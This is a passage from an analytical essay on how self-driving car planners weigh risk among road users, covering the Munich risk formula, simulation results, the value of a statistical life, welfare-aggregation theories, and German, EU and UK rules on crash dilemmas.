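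risk cost = a × B + b × E + c × M − a × R

The letters a, b and c are weights. B is the average risk to all road users, so minimising it is the same as minimising total risk. E is the average difference in risk between every pair of road users. M is the greatest harm anyone would suffer in a collision, raised to a power. Although Geisslinger and colleagues call M a maximin term, it leaves out the probability of the collision, which Leben's rule includes. R is a discount for road users responsible for the danger, based on the moral reasons that Kauppinen and others give.

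Geisslinger shows why the planner does not rely on any one of these terms. If it minimised only B, it would choose an even chance of maximum harm to one person over an even chance of moderate harm to each of two people. If it minimised only E, it would choose certain maximum harm to two people over a small risk to one of them, because the first option treats them equally. If it used only M, it could accept a much more probable harm to avoid a very unlikely disaster that is only slightly worse.

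### The Munich formula in the bus example

Consider only average risk and equality first. Among 22 people there are 231 pairs.

| | Braking, version 1 | Braking, version 2 | Swerving, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk (B) | 0.0082 | 0.0286 | 0.0191 |
| Sum of differences over all pairs | 1.89 | 1.89 | 8.78 |
| Average difference (E) | 0.0082 | 0.0082 | 0.0380 |

Both terms favour braking in version 1. In version 2, swerving lowers the average risk by 0.0095 but raises the average difference by 0.0298. The car therefore swerves if the weight on average risk is more than about 3.1 times the weight on equality.

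The equality term for braking is the same in both versions, although each child's risk is six times as high in version 2. As the children's risk rises, it moves further from the worker's, which is zero, and closer to the passenger's, which is higher, so the two changes cancel out. A term intended to make the distribution fairer therefore does not change with the children's risk, at least until their risk exceeds the passenger's.

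People who are in no danger can also change the result. Suppose 15 people are standing on the far pavement, where neither path could hurt them. In version 2, with equal weights on the two terms, adding them makes the car swerve instead of brake. Including them raises the average difference for braking from 0.0082 to 0.0170 and lowers it for swerving from 0.0380 to 0.0226, so equality counts much less against the swerve. It is hard to think of a moral reason why their presence should decide whether the car hits the worker.

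Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their 2022 simulations only as an example, and left society to agree on both the weights and the maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger later estimated weights from an online survey in which 247 people, mostly young men and mostly German, each answered nine questions about how to distribute risk. The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. Total risk therefore has about 4.5 times the weight of equality. On those two terms alone, the survey weights make the car swerve in version 2, whereas equal weights make it brake.

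Including the maximin term can reverse the decision again. The greatest harm in a collision is 0.10 to the passenger if the car brakes and 0.80 to the worker if it swerves. This difference of 0.70 is far larger than the differences in the other two terms, so without the power the maximin term would decide almost every choice. Raising the values to a higher power shrinks them. With the survey weights, the car brakes in version 2 for any power below about 24 and swerves for higher ones. Geisslinger set the power by experiment, to make the maximin term similar in size to the others on average. A seemingly technical setting can therefore determine whom the car hits, and giving the principles equal weights does not ensure that they have equal influence.

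All of this assumes that the planner can count the children, but Geisslinger acknowledges that it can't. In version 2, the planner would treat the bus as a single road user with a risk of 0.027, which would lower the total for braking from 0.63 to 0.117. All the terms would then favour braking, so a planner meant to minimise total harm would protect the worker, but only because it counted 20 children as one person.

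The responsibility term needs the most guesswork. The planner would discount the risk to a cyclist who breaks a traffic rule, for example, and apply a small discount to everyone in a motor vehicle, including the children, because vehicles bring danger to the road. If the discount for people in vehicles were a little over a third, the total-risk rule would go back to braking in version 2.

The 2022 formula also contains a mistake. It divides the total risk by the number of road users, but not the discount. With 22 people, anyone given a responsibility of more than about 5% would have a negative weight, so increasing their risk would improve a plan's score. Geisslinger and colleagues had intended to rule this out, and the dissertation corrects the mistake by dividing the discount too.

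### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which does not consider risk. They ran each through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They did not test the responsibility term, because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

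Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish planner, and put other people, especially vulnerable road users, at much lower risk. The standard planner was worst for everyone. But total harm to other road users in the simulated crashes was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attributed this discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

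The dissertation repeats the comparison with the survey weights and tests each principle separately. In the table, a harm score of 1 corresponds roughly to one serious injury. Vulnerable road users are also counted in the "other road users" column.

| Planner | The car | Other road users | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
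| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The combined planner causes less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish one, and almost the same total harm. This is good evidence that a planner can protect people outside the car with little added harm to those inside it. The case for combining the principles is weaker, because minimising total risk alone gives a slightly lower total than the combination and nearly the same harm to vulnerable road users. The difference of 0.08 in that harm is much too small to mean anything with so few crashes.

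Maximin is meant to protect whoever would suffer most, yet in these simulations it causes more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as minimising total risk does. The most likely reason seems to be that it ignores probability, so the car steers to avoid terrible collisions that would almost never happen. Leben's version, which includes probability, might do better, but the simulations did not test it.

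Adding a maximum acceptable risk to the combined planner reduced total harm more than changing the principles did. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. With a stricter limit of 1 in 1,000,000, it rose to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests it rose because the simulated traffic does not react, so a car that slows down or stops may be hit from behind by a driver who would brake in real life.

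For the same reason, these totals are not a forecast for real roads. The scenarios are also unusually hard. In a 2023 competition using scenarios from the same collection, the winning planners solved only 36% in one phase and 50% in the other. According to a press release from TUM, the university, the team had tested the planner only in simulation when the article came out, and intended to run road tests with a research vehicle.

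### Objections to the Munich planner

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the article in a comment, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they argue that some of the planner's principles have lost their original context and can directly conflict with one another in certain scenarios.

The Munich term, for example, takes Rawls's theory out of context. Rawls proposed the theory for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system, and he wanted to protect the people with the worst prospects in life. The Munich term protects whoever would fare worst in a particular collision, even if that person is rich and lucky in every other way.

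Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, but the dissertation contains the beginnings of one. Geisslinger accepts that the principles conflict and treats that conflict as the reason for combining them. In some simulated scenarios, the paths that two principles favoured were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. Geisslinger also describes the planner as an engineer's improvement on existing software, without claiming that it is a complete ethical theory. That is a fair answer to anyone who expected one, but it does not explain why a weighted sum is the right way to settle a conflict between principles, and the effect of the bystanders suggests that this particular sum is not.

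The two sides are closer on who should decide. According to *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review of a 2025 book by Paulo and Kirchmair, the book argues that the public has to choose whom cars should save. The Munich group also wants society to set the weights. But people can only choose weights sensibly if they know what the weights do. A voter who asked for "more equality" would probably not expect the result to depend on people standing safely on the pavement.

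Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. They argue that it ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each road user and in how well each can predict what the others will do. The first criticism seems wrong, because the Munich formula calculates a separate change of speed for each party and treats people without a vehicle around them differently. The second is right. A cyclist in front of a driverless car may not know that it is about to overtake, and the Munich calculation doesn't account for this.

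### The Eindhoven planner

The planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues built at Eindhoven calculates two risks for each pair of road users. One is the risk to the car, given its uncertainty about the other road user. The other is the risk to that road user, given their uncertainty about the car. Averaged over the other road users, these give an egoistic cost and an altruistic cost, and the collective cost is halfway between them:

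collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2

In one simulation, a car merging into a line of traffic accelerates into a narrow gap if the other drivers can predict its movements well, and otherwise slows down and waits for a larger one. Nobody yet has a good model of what other drivers expect a car to do, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set the level of uncertainty by hand and tried three values.

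The collective cost is the equal weighting tested in the 683 simulated scenarios described earlier, where it raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3%. These are percentages of different starting risks, so they do not show on their own that the exchange reduces harm overall. Better evidence is that the combined risk under the collective setting was equal to or lower than under the egoistic one. Most of the scenarios (547) were at T-junctions, where the egoistic car tended to turn in front of approaching traffic and the collective car tended to let it pass.

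The table sets the main rules side by side for the bus example, assuming that each planner can count everyone involved.

| Rule | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk to the car's own passenger | Swerve | Swerve |
| Lowest total risk, or Eindhoven's collective cost | Brake | Swerve |
| Lowest risk to people outside the car | Brake | Swerve |
| Leben's maximin | Brake | Brake |
| Munich, total risk and equality, equal weights | Brake | Brake |
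| Munich, total risk and equality, survey weights | Brake | Swerve |
| Evans and colleagues, altruist, ranked by age | Swerve | Swerve |
| Evans and colleagues, egoist, ranked by age | Brake | Brake |

Every rule that accounts for the size of everyone's risk has the car brake in version 1. The two rules that make it swerve either ignore people outside the car or put the children's rank ahead of the size of their risk. A manufacturer that programmed its cars to protect their own passengers would have them hit the worker in both versions. In version 2, the disagreement is over whether to add up risks or limit the risk to any one person, and better engineering will not remove it.

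### Learning to drive under an ethical cost

All these planners calculate the cost of each path as they drive. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the cost during training instead. Its system, like Waymo's, uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns from rewards and penalties in a simulator. It earns rewards for speed, progress and reaching its destination, with a separate limit on how much ethical cost it may build up. That cost consists of the Munich terms for total risk, equality and maximin, without responsibility.

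Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo. Dangerous moments were too rare in these recordings for the system to learn from them easily, so the researchers made it revisit them more often. They then tested it on 75 new scenarios, alongside a selfish version and a standard version with no penalty for risk. Under the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 for the ethical version, 0.099 for the selfish one and 0.398 for the standard one. The ethical version also had the lowest risk to the car itself, at 0.029, compared with 0.041 for the selfish version and 0.082 for the standard one.

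The large gap between the standard version and the other two supports the Munich finding that most of the benefit comes from considering risk at all. The difference between the ethical and selfish versions is less certain, because the variation across scenarios was about as large as the averages themselves. The difference also depended on the network's design. When Li and Okhrin removed the part that stores information about recent events, the ethical version put other people at more risk than the selfish one did (0.213 against 0.158).

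Designers who train a system must still set exchange rates between outcomes. In Li and Okhrin's rewards, reaching the destination earns 25 points, hitting a vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, the same as driving off the road. They give no moral argument for these numbers. The ethical cost is supposed to correct for them, but its limit applies to the expected total over a drive, averaged across all the situations the car might meet. A system can therefore stay within the limit and still take a very high risk in a rare encounter like the one with the bus, if its ordinary driving is safe enough to keep the average down.

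## General theories for trading lives, safety and resources

Li and Okhrin's penalty of 15 points for hitting a cyclist is someone's judgment, as most such numbers are. When several people in an organisation each set their own values, the organisation can save fewer lives than its budget allows. Suppose one manager refuses any safety measure that costs more than $2 million per life saved, while another pays up to $10 million per life. The first manager has turned down four measures that would each have saved one life for $2.5 million. The second manager's most expensive measure saves one life for $10 million. If the company replaces that measure with the four that were turned down, it saves three more lives at no extra cost.

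This argument depends only on the two limits being different, not on what a life is worth. If both managers stopped at $2 million, or both at $10 million, moving money between them would gain nothing, although the company would spend very different amounts on safety in the two cases. Consistency therefore requires a single limit but does not determine what it should be.

The same waste can occur inside a planner. Suppose it slows the car at crossings even where preventing one injury takes 10,000 hours of passenger delay, but does not slow beside parked cars, where preventing one would take 2,500 hours. Using the 10,000 hours beside parked cars would prevent four injuries instead of one.

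A theory that replaces these separate judgments needs a common scale for harms such as a death, a broken leg and a late arrival. It also needs a rule for adding up gains and losses to different people, and a way to treat uncertain outcomes.

### Comparing 587 life-saving measures

The cost of saving a year of life varies widely between safety measures. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to controls on benzene, and restated each as a net cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

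Tengs and John Graham, who had supervised the research at Harvard, then looked for a better way to divide spending among 185 measures that had national data. They concluded in 1996 that the same money could save 60,200 more lives a year, or that the country could save the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less.

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objected that much of this money was not being spent. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental controls, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of them into force. Tengs said the study had assumed that only 20 of the 185 measures were not in use at all, so it must have counted at least 59 controls that no agency required as partly or fully in use. Tengs said experts had thought some of these controls might be in use anyway, but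 Heinzerling found it implausible that firms would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. Tengs (2002) answered the criticisms in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, and Heinzerling replied that the assumed rates of use were still missing.

This is a serious problem for the figure of 60,200, because a manager cannot move money out of a measure that nobody paid for. The extra lives saved through medicine may depend on money supposedly released from unused toxin controls, so the figure is in doubt even though only about 5% of the extra lives came from toxin control itself. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls that no agency ever adopted. Regulators often rejected such controls because of their cost, which suggests that regulators were less haphazard than the range of prices implies. The two-manager argument is still valid, but this research doesn't establish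 how many lives the United States was losing in that way.

The estimates were also shaky. One analyst had put the cost of controlling arsenic at glass plants at $2.3 million per year of life saved, while another had put it at $51 million. The study counted only deaths, so it left out any lung disease that a control also prevented.

Heinzerling worried that opponents of regulation would exploit the results. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, Graham argues from experience in the White House between 2001 and 2006 that weighing costs against benefits can also help life-saving rules win approval.

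### The value of a statistical life

Comparing safety measures by cost per life saved shows which are cheapest, but not which cost too much. To decide that, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, the sum a population would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) give an example in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. If people will pay an average of $10 each to reduce their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people will together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Hubbell and Krupnick stress that this figure is not the value of a human life.

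Older studies often instead valued a life by the income the person would have earned. Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined 24 studies that put a dollar value on lives, and 15 of them used this method. It assigns almost no value to the life of a retired person.

Economists now estimate what people will pay from surveys, from purchases such as safer cars and bicycle helmets, and from wages. In a wage study, they compare jobs with different death rates after allowing for education, experience and whatever else affects pay. Suppose one job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,420 more than an otherwise similar one:

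value of a statistical life = $1,420 / 0.0001 = $14.2 million

Ten thousand workers in that job together receive $14.2 million for a risk that will kill one of them on average. The wage figures are invented, but $14.2 million is the official value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets for transport analyses with a base year of 2025. The guidance took effect in its current form in March 2026. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million.

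Wages are imperfect evidence of how much people value safety, because workers may not know how dangerous a job is or may have no other offer, and people who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than most. Richer people can also pay more for safety. The department's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* raises the figure in proportion to real incomes over time. If the same reasoning were applied between people, a passenger with twice the income would be valued at twice as much. Agencies avoid this by using one figure for everybody, which is a moral decision that does not follow from the wage data.

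Putting a dollar value on preventing a death can show when a machine weighs one harm badly against another. In the scores from Teller and Lombrozo's patent, a missed turn counts as much as a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. If one in ten of the pedestrians hit would die, and preventing a death is worth $14.2 million, then avoiding that chance is worth 0.0005 × 0.1 × $14.2 million, or $710, for the deaths alone, which is more than most passengers would pay to avoid missing a turn.

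The value of a statistical life is much less help in choosing between the bus and the road worker. If every death has the same value, that value multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The figure is also derived from very small risks. Someone who accepts $1,420 for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death would not necessarily accept $5.7 million for a 40% chance, even though both amounts imply about the same value per life. The measure is therefore better suited to settings such as speed and lane position, which spread small risks over many people, than to emergencies.

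Someone must also decide whose lives the budget should save. GiveWell, which recommends charities, estimates that malaria nets avert the death of a child under five for about $7,000. A donor could therefore avert about 2,000 such deaths with $14.2 million. The consistency argument favours moving the money to malaria nets, but the official $14.2 million figure measures only what Americans will pay for their own safety.

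### Changes in official use

The EPA was one of two US agencies that changed their practice in early 2026. In its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, it announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (EPA, 2026). It argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision, and said it would count only emissions until it trusted its models enough to value the benefits again. The analysis estimates the industry's net saving from the rule at $33.8 to $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate, but lists the change in nitrogen oxides only in tons.

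Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA had reported ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that cost estimates are uncertain too. Hubbell has a stake in this because he led the EPA team that built its software for estimating benefits. But the reply seems right on the main point. Most of EPA's doubts are about how many deaths a ton of pollution causes, and a wide range would express such doubts better than no estimate. A spokesperson told Axios, for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that not monetizing an effect on health is different from not valuing it. That is true, but an official who approves the rule must still weigh tons of pollution against dollars, and nobody outside the agency can check how many dollars the official treats a ton as worth.

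Outside researchers still estimate the harm from pollution in dollars. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (Fann, Mork and Hubbell, November 2026) puts the cost of extra air pollution from repealing US vehicle and power-plant standards at about $780 billion.

The other change concerned age. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance from 2024 under which its analysts would test rules using a value of about $26 million for the life of a person under 18, twice the value for an adult. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the evidence came from only four surveys, and it made no sense for the value of a life to halve on an eighteenth birthday. The Commission went back to a single value for all ages. The notice also mentions the outcry in 2003 when EPA used a lower value for people over 65.

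Weighting lives by age would affect when a driverless car swerves. In version 2, if each child counted double, a car that minimises total risk would swerve to protect as few as seven children, rather than only 13 or more.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists often count years of life instead of lives, and adjust them for health. A year in full health counts as 1 quality-adjusted life year, death counts as 0, and a year in poor health falls in between. To find the weight for a condition, researchers might ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with it. An answer of eight gives a weight of 0.8.

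Quality-adjusted life years put injuries and deaths on one scale, whereas the Munich harm formula counts a bad fracture and a death the same. Suppose an injury lowers somebody's quality weight from 1 to 0.6 for their remaining 40 years. That person loses 16 quality-adjusted years and would lose 40 by dying at the same age, so avoiding one death is worth as much as avoiding two and a half such injuries.

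But the same arithmetic makes some people's deaths count for less. If a wheelchair user has 40 years left at a weight of 0.8, that person's death counts as a loss of 32 quality-adjusted years, while the death of a runner of the same age counts as a loss of 40. All else being equal, a planner using these numbers would steer towards the wheelchair user. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, since people who already have a disability then get lower priority because of it. The weights also tend to come from members of the public without the condition, who often rate it worse than people living with it do.

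One solution is to count every year of life saved as a full year, whatever the person's health. This removes the discrimination between the runner and the wheelchair user, but it gives a treatment no extra credit for making the added years healthier. Car designers could more easily use an average loss for each type of injury, whoever the victim is.

Older people count for less because they have fewer years left. A 10-year-old with 70 years to live counts twice as much as a 45-year-old worker with 35, so if the passenger is 45, the number of children needed to justify a swerve again falls from 13 to seven. This is easier to defend than the disability weights. Everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that favours the young can treat people equally over their whole lives, whereas disability weights count a person disabled from birth for less at every age.

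Discounting, which gives future years less weight, can undo much of this advantage. Tengs and colleagues discounted by 5% a year, so the last of 42 years saved counted as about an eighth of a year. At that rate, the child's 70 years are worth 1.18 times the worker's 35, and the car would swerve only if the bus carried at least 11 children. Tengs argued that without discounting, it would always be better to bank the money and save more people later. Heinzerling answered that lives do not earn interest and that many protective measures cannot wait. Designers who choose a planner's discount rate take a side in this dispute, perhaps without realising it.

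### Harsanyi's argument for a plain sum

Whatever the unit, somebody has to combine it across people. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that supports simply adding up. It has three assumptions:

- Each person ranks risky options by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.
- The ranking for society as a whole works in the same way.
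- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society, and if everyone prefers one of them, society does too.

It follows that the value of an option to society, W, is a weighted sum of its values to individuals:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's expected utility and a₁ is that person's weight. By the third assumption, W depends only on the individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two options, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities under the two options, and by the second assumption W must also be the average of its two values. Only a weighted sum always satisfies this condition, apart from an added constant that does not affect the ranking.

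Adding the square roots of people's utilities, for example, fails the test. Suppose one fair coin toss decides whether two people both end up with a utility of 100 or both with 0. The square roots add up to 20 or 0, an average of 10. But each person's expected utility is 50, and the square roots of 50 and 50 add up to about 14.

If all the weights are equal and a serious injury is equally bad for everyone, the theorem supports minimising total risk, so the car swerves in version 2. But the theorem does not prove that the weights are equal, so somebody must decide how a unit of utility for the worker compares with a unit for a child. Amartya Sen also objected that utility in this sense only represents a person's preferences among risky options and may not measure how well that person's life is going.

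### Diamond's objection

Peter Diamond, another economist, attacked the second assumption in 1967. His case was abstract, but it applies easily to driving. Suppose a car has to hit one of two cyclists, who would be hurt equally badly. It could always hit the one on the left or choose at random. Harsanyi's sum is the same either way. Diamond thought the random choice was better because it gives each person a fair chance.

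This is close to Taurek's reason for tossing a coin, and many people will find it persuasive. But once the coin has picked the cyclist on the left, the two outcomes are exactly as they were before the toss, so a rule that favors tossing seems to require another toss. A defender of the rule can reply that this cyclist has already had a fair chance. If so, the value of an option depends on what happened earlier, and the planner has to keep a record of it.

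On the road, chance has often already settled who will be harmed, as a coin toss would, since neither cyclist could have known which side would be dangerous. Diamond's objection matters more when a rule repeatedly picks out the same people, as the swerving rule does with road workers. A coin toss inside the car would be a poor remedy for that, because workers would still face many more tosses than anyone else.

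### Extra weight for the worse off

Derek Parfit proposed in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Matthew Adler developed the idea for public policy in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). The usual method is to apply a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to each person's welfare and then add the results.

Suppose Ann has a welfare of 16 and Ben has 64, and there is enough money either to raise Ann to 25 or to raise Ben to 79. Maximising total welfare would give the money to Ben, who would gain 15 to Ann's 9. Maximising the sum of the square roots of welfare would give it to Ann, because her square root would rise from 4 to 5 and Ben's only from 8 to about 8.9. A large enough benefit to Ben would still outweigh Ann's, which it could not do under maximin. People in no danger add the same amount to every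 option, so bystanders on the pavement cannot change the decision, whereas they can under the Munich formula.

When outcomes are uncertain, designers can apply the curve either to each person's expected welfare (ex ante) or to their actual welfare afterward (ex post). In version 2 of the bus example, if welfare is 1 without a serious injury and 0 with one, the worker's expected welfare is 0.6 if the car swerves. The table gives the total loss, compared with a world in which nobody is at risk, when the curve is applied to expected welfare.

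| Curve applied to each person's expected welfare | Loss if the car brakes | Loss if the car swerves | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 0.63 | 0.42 | Swerve |
| Square root | 0.32 | 0.24 | Swerve |
| Minus the reciprocal | 0.65 | 0.69 | Brake |

The reciprocal gives much more priority to the worse off than the square root does, and only the reciprocal protects the worker. The theory does not determine how strong that priority should be.

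If the square root applies to how people end up, every serious injury lowers the total by exactly 1, so the rule counts expected injuries and the car swerves. Adler prefers this ex post approach, but it can make a person worse off in expectation even when nobody else is involved. For example, a certain welfare of 49 ranks higher than an even chance of 100 or 0, which has an expected welfare of 50, because the square root of 49 is 7 and the average of the square roots of 100 and 0 is 5. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that this is a mistake, since a person alone has nobody to be worse off than. The ex ante approach avoids that result but conflicts with Harsanyi's second assumption, as Diamond's coin does.

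Both approaches require knowing how well off people are. A car cannot detect whether the worker has had a hard life, so its designers would have to give everybody the same starting level, as in the table.

### Goods that may not be comparable

The theories so far assume that all goods can be measured on one scale. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some cannot, because sometimes neither of two options is better and they are not equally good either. Suppose a road authority can either straighten a dangerous bend, which would prevent one death in ten years, or keep the ancient wood in its way, and it cannot rank the two. If the options were equally good, making the road scheme one dollar cheaper would make it the better option. It does not seem to, so perhaps they are not equally good.

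An obvious reply is that the authority will either cut down the wood or leave it standing. Finkel and Johnson (2018) note that society routinely trades lives for money, through inaction as well as regulation, however firmly people believe that life is priceless. If a planner always slows the car down when the delay per injury prevented is below a certain limit, and never when it is above, anyone who studies enough of its decisions can work out its exchange rate between delay and injuries.

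Yet Raz could accept all of this. The two managers' choices also reveal exchange rates, $2 million and $10 million, and they do not show that either is right. But incomparability does not justify letting a machine settle each case afresh, because a planner that used $2 million at one junction and $10 million at the next would waste lives just as the managers do. If several rates are reasonable, somebody still has to pick one for the car to use everywhere.

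## What laws and official codes require

Governments have made some of these choices for manufacturers. But most official texts on driverless cars are only advisory, and the binding ones leave open some choices a planner has to make. Germany has gone further than most countries. It published a non-binding ethics code in 2017 and passed an act in 2021 that made part of the code law.

### The German ethics code

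The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister appointed, wrote the code. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Two months after the commission reported, the government adopted a plan to put the code's 20 rules into practice, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird.

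The commission wanted cars to avoid dilemmas by driving defensively and posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. If a crash is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals where this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that following this rule could still lead to injuries. For example, a car that hits a road tanker to spare a cyclist may cause an oil spill that injures other people. It kept the rule because present technology can follow it and it should work in most cases.

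For harm to people, the code has four provisions:

- The car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce the number of injuries, and the commission used a version of the ex ante argument to reconcile them. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court had struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The commission accepted that judgment but thought programming was different, because nobody knows in advance whom a car will hit. If the software lowers everyone's risk,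 then at the time of programming it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

This argument requires the programming to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Hardly any software would meet this condition if it were read strictly, since even improved brakes help some people more than others. A looser reading requires only that everybody gain something, but the swerving rule could still fail in version 2, because road workers may lose more from it than they gain.

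The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classed any killing or serious injury by a driverless car as a wrong. Its members could not agree about cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save, and they asked for more research. The bus example isn't quite such a case, because the worker is safe until the car swerves.

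The commission also did not think that anyone could write a complete rule. In its view, a choice between one life and another depends on the situation, including how the people in it behave, so engineers cannot fully standardise the choice or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. That may well be right, but it doesn't help engineers much, because their car will still either brake or swerve.

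### What Germany made law

The 2021 act requires every driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. In translation, the system must:

- be designed to avoid and reduce damage;
- where alternative harm to different legal interests is unavoidable, take account of the importance of those interests, with the protection of human life having the highest priority;
- where alternative danger to human lives is unavoidable, provide for no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics.

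Legal interests are the things the law protects, such as life, health and property. "Alternative" means that the car can spare one of them only by harming or endangering another.

This wording comes from the government's bill (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). The parliamentary transport committee left the three conditions unchanged (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur*, 2021). Parliament's research service still described them as current law in May 2026 (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026).

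The three conditions include neither the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor its cautious approval of reducing injuries. The number of people on a bus is not a personal characteristic, so the act does not clearly forbid a planner from counting them. But under the official reasons for the bill, any rule for dilemmas must respect the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, which was central to the airliner judgment, and anyone weighing one legal interest against another must consider the points the commission raised. A court could therefore interpret the act as including some of the code.

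The act applies to few cars so far. Driverless cars may operate only in areas that the authorities have approved, and European type approval, which lets a manufacturer sell a model across the EU, covered at most 1,500 such vehicles a year when the research service wrote. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), a bill from January 2026, allows cars with that approval on German roads and leaves the three conditions unchanged. The bill appears to have become law on 12 May 2026, when the ordinance on operating these cars, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), was last amended.

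The type-approval regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2022 is also binding. It contains the same ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics and adds that protecting people outside the car must not have lower priority than protecting people inside it. The EU's better-known AI Act requires transparency and human oversight but prescribes no substantive moral rules, as *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) points out.

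### Codes and laws elsewhere

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission instead treated a dilemma as an extreme case of the risk management a car does all the time. On this view, what a car does in an unavoidable crash can be ethical if it follows from how the car spreads risk in ordinary driving, provided the aim is safer roads and more equal risk between kinds of road user. The Munich planner broadly fits this description.

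The group's recommendations are not binding. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report two that are relevant to road workers: no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls, and cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but in which every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus, which few people would accept. Regulators could check for such a pattern by comparing injuries across groups, without judging each crash. But the result depends on how they define the groups. If they count road workers as pedestrians, a larger fall in injuries among other pedestrians could hide a rise among workers. Koopman and Widen list road workers separately, alongside children, among the groups onto whom risk should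 not shift.

In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission recommended in 2022 that the rules should avoid transferring risk to vulnerable groups. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is binding, but it leaves the content of the rules to a statement of safety principles that ministers must write. The principles must aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government began collecting evidence for the statement in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. A standard based on careful drivers gives little guidance in the case of the bus and the worker, because a careful driver might do either.

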